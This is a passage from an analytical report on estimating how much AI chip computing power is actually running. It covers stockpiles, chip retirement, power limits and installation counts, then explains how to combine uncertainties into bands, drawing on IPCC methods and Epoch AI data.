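A lack of import approval can also keep shipped chips from running. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, puts the number of Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong at about 600,000. They are meant for mainland China, but Beijing has not approved large-scale imports. The number comes from two unnamed people, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to questions about the chips.

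An H200 has the same peak throughput as an H100, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100e. That is more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power available to China. A count of shipments to China and Hong Kong would include all of these chips, but they provide no computing power while they are in storage. Reuters does not report who owns them, which determines whether Nvidia's revenue also includes them.

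The stockpile exists despite strong demand. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 chips, and smaller numbers have arrived by indirect routes. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Even if all of those chips came from the stockpile, some 400,000 would remain.

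Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed H200s have to stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. At Epoch AI's figure of roughly 1,450 watts per installed H200, 600,000 chips would need about 870 megawatts, not counting cooling.

An analyst should subtract a known stockpile before applying a general operating share. Suppose 700,000 H200s had reached Hong Kong and the mainland, and 600,000 of them were in storage. Applying an operating share of 75% to the full 700,000 would give 525,000 running chips. Applying it only to the 100,000 outside storage would give 75,000. The estimate should still list the stockpile separately, because Beijing could release it at any time and the chips would then take only weeks or months to install.

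### Failure and retirement

Broken chips account for only a small part of the gap between chips shipped and chips running. Epoch AI compares two records of GPU failures. Ostrouchov and colleagues tracked 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per GPU every nine years. Many of these faults were probably repairable. If each one took a chip out of service for two weeks to a month, between 0.4% and 3% of chips would be out of service at any time.

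Retirement is permanent, so it matters more in the long run. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals. If every chip lasts T years, the retired share of all chips ever shipped is 1 ÷ g^T. The table compares this share with the loss from installation delays.

| Yearly growth of cumulative shipments | Not yet running, one-quarter delay | Retired, six-year life | Retired, three-year life |
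|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 2-fold | 16% | 2% | 13% |
| 1.5-fold | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| 1.2-fold | 4% | 33% | 58% |

As long as shipments triple every year, ignoring retired chips overstates running capacity by at most a few per cent. This is consistent with Nvidia's accounts, where Compute revenue in fiscal year 2023, which roughly matches calendar 2022, was about 4% of the total from then until October 2025. Those older chips were also slower.

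Chip lifetime matters more if sales stop growing. Vendors sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, which brought the total sold to 20 million. If they sold the same amount in each of the next three years, the total would reach 60 million by the end of 2028. If chips last three years, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, a third of the total, would have stopped running by then. If chips last six years, only about 1% of the total would have.

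The formula also understates retirement when lifetimes vary, because some chips from the large recent batches fail early. In a separate analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and found a total capacity of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Cutting the average life to three years lowered this to about 3 × 10²¹. Rounding exaggerates the drop, but it is still larger than a fixed three-year life would produce at that analysis's growth rate of 2.3-fold a year.

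A chip can still run after it has lost all its value on the books. Goedecke, writing on a personal blog, cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Analysts disagree about how long chips stay useful, but their dispute is about accounting. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry expected large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. The research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated.

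Owners can also switch off working chips early. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre short of power may earn more by using an old chip's electricity to run a new one. Based on Epoch AI's installed power figures, a megawatt supports about 340 H100e of A100s or 1,130 H100e of GB300s, so replacing A100s with GB300s would more than triple a site's peak throughput on the same power. Owners with spare power have much less reason to retire working chips.

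### Power as a ceiling

Chips can't run without electricity, so the power supply gives an upper limit:

Running chips ≤ power available ÷ power per installed chip

Both numbers have to cover the same equipment. An H100 can draw 700 watts, but it also needs a share of its server, the other computing equipment and the cooling. The number of H100s that 100 megawatts can support depends on how much of this the analyst includes:

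| What the power per chip includes | Watts per H100 | H100s on 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Chip only | 700 | 143,000 |
| Chip and server | 1,275 | 78,000 |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1,453 | 69,000 |
| Whole data centre | 1,750 | 57,000 |

Dividing a whole data centre's power by the chip's rated power therefore gives 2.5 times too many chips. The last row uses Epoch AI's general allowance of 2.5 times the chip's rated power. With the same allowance, Epoch AI estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. If the world's AI data centres had only 24 gigawatts in total, chips accounting for about a fifth of that demand would have to be off.

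OpenAI is the best case for this method because it has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100e as follows:

1. Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it is IT power and a 10% chance that it is the power of whole data centres. In the second case, it divides by 1.1 to 1.7 to remove cooling and other overheads.
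2. Allow for rounding and reporting errors. The median then comes to 1,950 megawatts of IT power.
3. Divide each year's added power among chip models according to Nvidia's sales, shifted by the installation delay.
4. Divide each model's power by the IT power per chip, which is 1,453 watts for an H100 or H200 and 2,090 for a GB200.
5. Convert the chips to H100e and add them up.

The median is 1.74 million H100e. As a rough check, Epoch AI's model has about 1.48 H100s or H200s for every Blackwell chip. Together these 2.48 chips draw about 4,240 watts and provide 4.0 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. The check leaves out older A100s, which probably explains most of the difference.

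The estimate depends a lot on the mix of chips. The same power would support 1.34 million H100e if every chip were an H100, and 2.36 million if every chip were a GB200. The estimate also depends on whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers whole data centres. If it does, the result would be just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. It divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices, after adjusting for growth during the year, and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000.

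An estimate based on power in use counts only installed chips, so it needs no deduction for delivery delays, but one based on planned power may. TechSpot reported an estimate from Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the AI data centres planned for the United States in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts that year, but only about 5 were under construction. If cooling adds 20% to the IT power, 16 gigawatts could run about 6 million GB300s, but 5 gigawatts could run only 1.9 million. The Information also found that many announced multi-gigawatt sites won't reach full power for years.

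### Known installations as a floor

Counting chips at known sites gives a lower limit on how many are running. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of large AI models for systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. They counted chips on one campus as one system and included systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time, which by March 2025 meant at least 2,000 H100e. For their analysis, they removed planned systems, doubtful ones and likely duplicates.

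The confirmed systems held about 1.2 million chips, while public estimates of production added up to 9.6–13.1 million. Pilz and colleagues put their overall coverage at 10–20% of existing capacity, but it varies widely:

| Chips or owner | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| A100 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | Less than 4% |
| H20 | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
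| ByteDance's H100-generation chips | 3% |

Dividing the 1.2 million by the coverage would give a world total, but not an independent check on shipments. Pilz and colleagues estimated the coverage largely from production figures, so the result would mostly reproduce those figures. It would also distort the mix of chips. The dataset has 95,000 TPUs, and even ten times that number is less than a quarter of the more than 4 million that Google is thought to have had.

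The dates when systems started running are also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues usually used the date when someone first reported a system, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it started. Whether a single building phase is running can change the count of running chips substantially. SpaceX's two Colossus data centres had about 554,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The next phase would add 278,000, and Epoch AI gives only a one-in-three chance that any of it was running by then.

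Together with Amazon's Indiana campus, which had about 470,000 H100e, these sites indicate that at least roughly a million H100e were running at the end of 2025, only 5% of what vendors had sold. Site counts can show that a particular company's chips are running, but they hardly narrow the estimate of the share running worldwide.

### A range for the operating share

To avoid deducting the same loss twice, each one has to go into either the operating share (S) or the MFU (U):

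| Loss | Factor |
|---|---|
| Chip in transit, in storage or awaiting installation | S |
| Chip without power | S |
| Chip broken or retired | S |
| Chip installed but without a job | S |
| Restart within a training run | U |
| Chip waiting for memory or for other chips | U |
| Chip serving a model with few users | U |

The fourth row has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI doesn't model how often available chips sit idle, and public figures for whole fleets are scarce. Idle time is probably modest at present because chips are in short supply. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. Owners can also rent out spare chips, as SpaceX did when it rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for a reported $15 billion a year at most. A reasonable guess is that 80–95% of working chips are running a job.

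Some published MFU figures already count idle chips as zero. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 chips average an MFU of 22% and the other 100 are idle. The average over all 1,000 is about 20%. An analyst can either multiply 22% by 0.9, the share of chips running, or use the 20% directly. Multiplying 20% by 0.9 would adjust for the idle chips twice.

For a world stock that triples every year, the pieces combine like this:

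| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed and powered | 60% | 76% | 87% |
| Neither broken nor retired | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Assigned to a job | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Operating share | 45% | 66% | 82% |

The first row assumes delays of two quarters, one quarter and half a quarter. The three rows are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest, so a sensible default range is 50–80%, with a central value of 65%. There is about an 80% chance that this range contains the true share, which is again a judgement.

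If an estimate starts from power in use or from chips known to be running, only the last two losses apply, and the operating share is about 75–95%, with a central value of 87%. About 1.5 million of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be operating at a given time. The 80% in the opening example is reasonable for a cluster like that, but it is at the top of the range for chips known only from shipments.

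## Combining the uncertainties into a band

Analysts estimate delivered compute by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so they have to work out how uncertain the result is. Compilers of national greenhouse-gas inventories face the same problem, because they multiply the amount of an activity, such as burning coal, by its emissions per unit. *Uncertainties* (Frey, Penman and colleagues, 2006), a chapter of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidelines, describes methods that apply to chips almost unchanged.

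### Factors instead of percentages

Plus-or-minus percentages describe small errors well and large ones badly. "Plus or minus 100%" runs from zero to twice the estimate, but no analyst believes that $10 billion of server imports might contain zero chips. When inputs are multiplied together, one that is half its true value puts the result off by a factor of two, and so does one that is double, although the first error is −50% and the second is +100%.

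Frey and colleagues describe large uncertainties as factors. A "factor of two" means a range from half the central value to double it, and a "factor of n" means a range from the central value divided by n to n times that value. A factor of 10 is an order of magnitude.

Logarithms make these factors easy to combine, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Halving and doubling also become steps of equal length. The product of many uncertain positive numbers tends towards a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm tends towards a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a long tail of high values and never goes below zero.

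The middle of a range on this scale is the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. For prices of $30,000 to $50,000, it is about $38,700, close to the ordinary midpoint of $40,000. For a range of 10% to 80%, it is about 28%, while the ordinary midpoint is 45%.

A band that is "within a factor of two" has a high end four times its low end. To avoid confusion, "within a factor of" here means the distance from the centre in either direction, and "high-to-low ratio" means the whole width.

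### A worked example: $10 billion of servers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country imports $10 billion of servers and re-exports none. The analyst gives each of the following ranges a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Factor | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the value that is AI servers | 60% | 95% | 75.5% | 1.58 |
| Price per accelerator | $30,000 | $50,000 | $38,700 | 1.67 |
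| 16-bit peak per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.58 × 10¹⁵ | 2.50 |
| Operating share | 60% | 90% | 73.5% | 1.50 |
| MFU | 25% | 45% | 33.5% | 1.80 |

The range for peak throughput covers everything from a shipment of H100s to a shipment of GB300s. The midpoints give the central estimate:

- Chips: $10 billion × 0.755 ÷ $38,700 = about 195,000
- Peak throughput: 195,000 × 1.58 × 10¹⁵ = 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
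- Delivered: 3.1 × 10²⁰ × 0.735 × 0.335 = 7.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The crudest way to get a band is to calculate the total twice, first with every input at the end of its range that lowers the result, then with every input at the end that raises it. With a 60% AI share, a price of $50,000 and the lowest value of everything else, the servers deliver 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. With the opposite ends, they deliver 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 18 times as much.

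That range is far too wide if the five errors are unrelated. Each factor has a 5% chance of lying beyond its unfavourable end, so the chance that all five do is about one in three million.

The alternative treats each range as the 90% interval of an independent lognormal distribution. The widths then combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

log R = √[(log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + …]

Each r is one factor's high-to-low ratio, and R is the ratio for the result. Any base of logarithm works. In base 10, the example looks like this, with the largest contribution first:

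| Factor | Log of high ÷ low | Squared | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip (chip mix) | 0.398 | 0.158 | 46% |
| MFU | 0.255 | 0.065 | 19% |
| Price per accelerator | 0.222 | 0.049 | 14% |
| AI share | 0.200 | 0.040 | 12% |
| Operating share | 0.176 | 0.031 | 9% |

Before rounding, the squares add up to 0.344. The square root is 0.586, and 10 to that power is about 3.9, so the top of the band is about 3.9 times the bottom. Splitting that width equally on a log scale gives a factor of about two on each side of the centre, or a range of roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

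A similar rule for percentages is common in inventories, but logarithms are worth the extra work here. Frey and colleagues consider the percentage rule reasonably accurate when the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is below about 30% of the mean. Each of the five inputs is below that limit, but the standard deviation of their product is over 40% of its mean. The percentage rule would give about ±68%, or 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.3 × 10²⁰, and both ends of that range are too low.

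### Where better evidence helps most

Squaring makes the widest factor count for much more than the others. The chip mix contributes nearly half of the total, although its ratio of 2.5 is only moderately larger than the MFU's 1.8. Learning the exact mix would reduce the high-to-low ratio from 3.9 to 2.7, while learning the exact operating share would reduce it only to 3.6. A packing list that names the server models is therefore more useful than extensive research into installation delays.

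A very uncertain input can have little effect on the estimate. For Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI tested Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 20% and 80% of the power supply. The estimate moved only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e, because Trainium2 and the other chips provide broadly similar computing power per watt.

The ranking depends on the ranges, and many real cases are more uncertain than the example. The default ranges suggested earlier were 15–40% for training MFU and 50–80% for the operating share, each with an 80% probability. Widening them to 90% and using them in the same calculation raises the high-to-low ratio from 3.9 to about 6. MFU then contributes the most, nearly half of the total, and the chip mix falls to about a quarter.

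The shape of the distributions matters less. If every value within a range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale and values outside it were impossible, the ratio would be about 3.6 instead of 3.9, so it's more useful to debate where the ranges end than how values are distributed within them.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The formula assumes independent lognormal inputs. Monte Carlo simulation works without either assumption, and Epoch AI uses it for many of its estimates of chip sales and computing capacity. A computer tries out thousands of possible combinations of the inputs:

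1. The analyst chooses a distribution for each input and specifies which inputs tend to rise or fall together.
2. The computer draws one random value for each input.
3. It multiplies them as in any other estimate and stores the result.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results settle down.
5. It sorts the results and reads off the middle value and the two ends of the band.

For the last step, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* takes the median as the central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of a 90% interval.

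Three draws for the $10 billion of servers might look like this:

| | First draw | Second draw | Third draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 71% | 88% | 82% |
| Price per accelerator | $43,000 | $34,000 | $36,000 |
| Peak per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Operating share | 78% | 66% | 81% |
| MFU | 30% | 41% | 38% |
| Delivered (FLOP/s) | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

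The first two draws have quite different inputs but similar results, because a high value for one factor offsets a low value for another. The third has high or favourable values for nearly every input, and its result is just above the band. Frey and colleagues suggest either using a fixed number of runs, such as 10,000, or stopping once the 95% range is stable to within 1%. A spreadsheet can do this for five inputs.

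JCGM's *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), the international guide to Monte Carlo methods in measurement, points out that the calculation and the input distributions together determine a single distribution for the result. The simulation only approximates that distribution, so more runs make the answer smoother but don't add any knowledge about chips. All the judgement goes into setting up the calculation and choosing the input distributions, where Epoch AI admits to some guesswork.

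Simulation is most useful where the formula fails. For example, a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 60% to 95% gives the AI share about a 2% chance of exceeding 100%, which is impossible. A simulation can instead use a distribution that stops at 100%.

Sampling can also handle either-or questions, such as whether published power figures cover whole data centres. Epoch AI's model for OpenAI treats them that way in 10% of draws, which makes the band lopsided. The low end is a factor of 1.39 below the median, and the high end is a factor of 1.26 above it.

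Where both methods apply, they should agree. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainties*, an update of the IPCC chapter, recommend running the simple formula as a check on the simulation. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a good test, because it is a product of three factors:

| Factor | 90% interval | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Google owns | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 1.38 |
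| Operating share | 55–88% | 1.60 |
| DeepMind's share of those in operation | 32–67% | 2.09 |

The formula gives a high-to-low ratio of 2.54. The simulation's band, 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, has a ratio of 2.52. Multiplying the extremes would have given a ratio of 4.6.

### Errors that move together

Faster chips tend to cost more, so the independent calculation for the $10 billion of servers includes combinations that rarely occur, such as the fastest chip at the lowest price. Errors in price and peak speed partly cancel. If the analyst assumes the servers hold GB300s when they hold H100s, the assumed speed is much too high, but the assumed price is also too high, which lowers the estimated chip count.

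A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 for perfect lockstep. For price and peak, the correction to the sum of squares is:

−2 × correlation × log r(price) × log r(peak)

With a correlation of 0.5, the high-to-low ratio falls from 3.9 to 3.2, and with a correlation of 1 it falls to 2.6. The correlation term has a minus sign because the calculation divides by price. When the calculation multiplies two factors that tend to rise together, the sign is plus and the band widens. For example, new chips are both more likely to be awaiting installation and less efficient once they run. A correlation of 0.5 between operating share and MFU would raise the ratio from 3.9 to 4.2.

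Multiplying all the extremes corresponds to the worst case, in which all five errors are perfectly correlated and push the result in the same direction. The 90% band would then have a ratio of 18. Frey and colleagues suggest that an analyst who doesn't know the correlations calculate the result once with independent inputs and once with completely correlated ones. If only one or two correlations are plausible, it makes sense to test those and treat the remaining inputs as independent.

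Shared errors also don't average out, however many chips, vendors or countries the estimate covers. Suppose the servers arrive in ten equal batches and the analyst misjudges the chip count of each by about 20%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors partly cancel, so the total is off by only about 6%. But if the analyst assumes an MFU of 40% for every batch and the true value is 30%, the capacity estimate for each batch is a third too high, and so is the total.

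Splitting an estimate into parts can make it look more certain than it is if the parts are drawn independently. Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling divided 2025 into the periods before, during and after the US ban on the H20. Independent draws for each period would have made the range for the year too narrow, so Epoch AI added a random multiplier shared by all three periods. It set the multiplier's size so that the spread for 2025 matched that for 2024, which it had modelled as a single period.

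To estimate the chips Google owns, Epoch AI drew the number of Nvidia GPUs and the number of TPUs independently, which it calls a simplification. An error in Google's total spending would make both counts too high or both too low, while an error in how Google divides that spending would make one too high and the other too low. The choice makes little difference here, because the range for the total would only widen from 4.25–5.85 million H100e to 4.0–6.1 million if both counts were always high or low together.

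Whether errors are independent matters more when an analyst averages two methods. Epoch AI's smuggling study has one estimate based on chips leaving legitimate channels and another based on sales inside China. Their high-to-low ratios are about 9 and 10, but the ratio for the combined estimate is only 5.5, because the simulation averages a draw from each. That narrowing is fully justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent, but the estimates share several cases and both rely heavily on journalists' investigations. If each draw used one method or the other instead of an average, the combined ratio would stay close to 10. The true uncertainty is probably between these two combined ratios.

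### What a band leaves out

The calculation covers only the errors the analyst puts into it. Paciornik and colleagues write that a precise estimate is of limited value if it isn't accurate. Frey and colleagues advise correcting known biases first, then calculating the band for the remaining random errors, and listing any causes of error the band doesn't include.

Unknown routes are one such cause. The $10 billion excludes servers that smugglers brought in or that importers declared as something else, so the true total could lie above the band even if the five ranges were chosen carefully. An estimate can include hidden trade explicitly, but its range will be wide. In Epoch AI's estimate from diverted chips, the main unknown is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. The article gives a 90% range of 10–80% for this share in the text and 10–60% in a footnote. By the squared-log calculation,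 this input accounts for about nine-tenths of the uncertainty with the first range and two-thirds with the second.

Using the wrong categories can cause errors as large as the band. Taiwanese and American records for customs code 8471.80 differ by a factor of 3.7, so an analyst who relied only on that code could be wrong by nearly the band's full width, even before considering prices or chip models. Counting each Blackwell die as a package doubles the chip count, enough to move the central estimate to the edge of the band.

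The totals also depend on definitions. Cloud companies use some of their chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that whether those chips are counted could change the two developers' totals by around 10–25%. A wider band wouldn't settle whether to count them.

The model itself may be wrong, as Epoch AI's first one for Trainium2 was. If its range of 2 to 3 million chips had been a 90% lognormal interval, the chance of a true value as low as 1.4 million would have been only a few in a million, which points to wrong assumptions rather than bad luck.

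An analyst who suspects a particular mistake can build it into the simulation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the $10 billion in servers had already left the country. The simulation then halves the result in one draw out of five. The low end of the band falls from 3.9 × 10¹⁹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the high end hardly changes.

Past errors are the best guide to the size of mistakes that nobody has thought of. Frey and colleagues suggest collecting provisional estimates and their later corrections to see how large the errors usually are. For AI chips, there are still too few corrections to establish a typical error. However, the revenue method fell about 15% short for both Blackwell and Cambricon, and the first Trainium2 estimate was 1.8 times too high. These errors are a good reason to distrust a band of ±10% for any vendor that doesn't publish unit sales.

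### Decisions that survive a factor of four

A band whose high end is four times its low end can still be useful if the estimate is far enough from the number that would change the decision. The table applies the example's 90% bands to four questions. The second question uses the band of 176,000 to 553,000 H100e for peak throughput, and the fourth uses the band of 138,000 to 275,000 for the chip count.

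| Question | Low end | High end | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the servers do 10²⁵ FLOP of training within a month? | Yes, in 3 days | Yes, in 19 hours | Yes |
| Do they exceed 5% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025? | No, 0.9% | No, 2.8% | Yes |
| Do they need more than 400 megawatts, at 2 kilowatts per chip? | No, about 280 | Yes, about 550 | No |
| Do they deliver more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s? | No | Yes | No |

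The first answer assumes that the owner can use the chips together, which doesn't follow from how many there are. On the numbers alone, the estimate is good enough for an official deciding whether the country could train a model above the EU's threshold, but an electricity company deciding how large a substation to build needs a better one.

For the last question, the distribution behind the band gives about a 25% chance that the true figure is above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which may be reason enough to act if missing such a build-up would be very harmful. The central estimate of 7.6 × 10¹⁹ alone would suggest "no" and hide that chance. Single figures also make analysts seem to disagree when they don't. For example, estimates of 6 × 10¹⁹ and 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for these servers look contradictory, but both lie well inside the band.

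Forecasters can convert uncertainty about the size of the stock into uncertainty about dates. A stock that triples every year, as cumulative shipments roughly did in 2025, doubles in about seven and a half months. With an estimate that is within a factor of two, forecasters can therefore date any given level of computing power to within seven or eight months either way. That is precise enough for deciding whether to prepare for a level this decade, but not for predicting the quarter in which a country will reach it.

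Some decisions need much better data than shipments can provide. For example, inspectors could not use bands like these to verify a treaty limit that allowed one country 20% more computing power than another, so they would have to count the chips.

### Ratios between countries and years

A comparison between two estimates can be less uncertain than either estimate, because an error that affects both cancels out. According to the IPCC's earlier guidance, in its *Introduction*, the trend in a country's emissions may be less uncertain than the level in any one year. Frey and colleagues give the British inventory for 2003 as an example. The 95% range for that year's emissions ran from 6% below the estimate to 17% above it, but the fall since 1990 was fairly well established at between 11% and 16%.

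The gain depends on how much of the error is shared. If two estimates have equally wide bands, then:

log R(ratio) = log R(level) × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

For two estimates like the one for the $10 billion of servers, each with a high-to-low ratio of 3.9, the ratio between them has the following width:

| Correlation between the two errors | High-to-low ratio of the comparison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
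| 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |

The comparison is more certain than the levels only when the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, the comparison is much less certain. A trend is sometimes no more certain than the level. In Finland's emissions inventory, for example, 2003 emissions had an uncertainty of about ±15%, and the estimated rise since 1990 was 42%, with a range of 25% to 65%. Most of the uncertainty comes from carbon stored in or released from land.

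Two countries that buy similar Nvidia servers from the same suppliers are easier to compare, because mistakes about prices, MFU and the customs baseline affect both estimates in much the same way. The United States and China are harder to compare, because smuggling, stockpiled H200s and Huawei's software affect only the Chinese estimate. Errors in the chip mix, the operating share and MFU may also differ between the two.

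Comparisons between years are reliable when the method and the kind of chip stay the same. They are less reliable when a new generation of chips arrives, because the chip mix, the largest source of error, then differs between the two years. Changing the method between the two years makes them less reliable still. Epoch AI's power-based estimates for OpenAI imply that capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025, while its spending-based estimates imply 3.2-fold growth. Dividing the 2025 figure from one series by the 2024 figure from the other would combine the errors of both.

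### How to report the result

**Significant figures.** JCGM considers one or perhaps two significant digits enough for an uncertainty. Epoch AI's page on AI developers gives the interval for OpenAI as 1.25–2.19 million H100e in one place and 1.24–2.17 million in another. The third digit is probably just noise from separate simulation runs, and "1.2 to 2.2 million" would cover both intervals. In the example, "195,000 chips" is useful for following the arithmetic, but the published figure should be "about 200,000".

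The width of a range depends on the probability it is meant to cover. For the $10 billion of servers, the same uncertainty gives a high-to-low ratio of 1.7 at 50% probability, 2.9 at 80%, 3.9 at 90% and 5.0 at 95%, so readers can't interpret a range without knowing its probability. Greenhouse-gas inventories use 95% and Epoch AI uses 90%, so an analyst has to convert one to the other's probability before comparing their widths.

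The estimate should state the number format in bits and specify that the ratings are dense. Mistaking a 16-bit total for an 8-bit one causes an error as large as the distance from the centre of the band to its edge.

An estimate should be dated to when the chips were counted, which can be much earlier than the date of publication. A stock that triples every year grows by almost 10% a month, so a figure six months out of date is too low by a factor of 1.7.

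Peak and delivered compute need separate figures, each with its own band, so that a reader with better information about MFU can start from the peak. In the example, peak throughput is known to within a factor of 1.8 and delivered compute to within a factor of 2. Multiplying the ends of the peak band by the ends of the other ranges would make the band for delivered compute too wide, with a high-to-low ratio of 8.5, so the analyst should also publish the input ranges and any assumed correlations.

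A full statement of the example, with an invented date, fits in a short paragraph:

Servers imported by 30 June 2026 for $10 billion have a peak throughput of about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s (16-bit, dense), with a 90% band of 1.7 × 10²⁰ to 5.5 × 10²⁰. Used for training, they would deliver about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with a 90% band of 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²⁰. The chip mix is the largest source of uncertainty. The bands treat all errors as independent and exclude smuggled, misdeclared and re-exported servers.

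## Published estimates for the world and for China taken apart

Epoch AI's total for the world and ChinaTalk's total for China both include enough detail for an outsider to rebuild them. Rebuilding them shows how well supported each part is and why some figures only seem to contradict each other.

### The world total

In January 2026, Epoch AI put the combined capacity of the chips in its sales database at more than 15 million H100e. In May, its figure was around 20 million. Most of the increase comes from filling in sales data for the end of 2025, rather than from growth between January and May.

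The median estimates in Epoch AI's table from late January add up to 18.1 million H100e. Most of the entries stop before the end of the year, on 26 October for Nvidia, 2 November for Google's TPUs and in September for AMD. The table also still has the mistaken count of 2.5 million Trainium2s. Correcting that count and extending each vendor's sales to 31 December at the same daily rate gives:

- Sum of the table: 18.1 million H100e
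- Trainium2s that Amazon didn't have: −0.7 million
- Nvidia's sales from 27 October: +1.8 million
- Google's TPUs from 3 November: +0.5 million
- AMD's fourth quarter: +0.2 million
- Total: 19.9 million

The 20 million figure therefore describes the end of 2025. At recent growth rates, using it as the total for May 2026 would miss roughly 30% of the stock.

Epoch AI's total covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By ChinaTalk's figures, China's other designers would add about 200,000 H100e, or 1%. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most other vendors, but older chips are too few and too slow to matter much. Nvidia's sales in all of 2022 came to only about 270,000 H100e. But the total also includes retired chips and chips not yet installed, which inflate it.

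Errors in the main entries are larger than these omissions. The January revision of the TPU estimates added about 800,000 H100e, and the Trainium2 correction removed about 700,000. If Nvidia shipped 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, Epoch AI's model undercounts by up to 1.2 million H100e. Each of these errors is about 4–6% of the total, and they partly cancel out. A 90% interval of 17 to 24 million H100e seems reasonable for the end of 2025, although that is a judgement.

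### Three growth rates

Epoch AI has published three growth rates that forecasters can easily mistake for competing estimates of the same thing.

| Growth per year | What is growing | Vendors | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Stock, without retired chips | Nvidia | Up to about the end of 2024 | 10 months |
| 3.3× | Quarterly sales | All five | 2022 to 2025 | 7 months |
| 2.5× | Quarterly sales | All five | Since 2024 | 9 months |

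The lowest rate is also the oldest, and comes from the 2025 analysis that put the total capacity of Nvidia's chips at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 4 million H100e. In Epoch AI's later table, Nvidia's cumulative sales passed that level in the last quarter of 2024, so the analysis predates nearly all of the boom in Blackwell sales.

To get the 3.3× figure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. The page presents the result as growth in the world's computing capacity, but the calculation uses sales. Sales and total capacity can grow at different rates because sales have not grown at a constant rate for long enough for the two rates to match.

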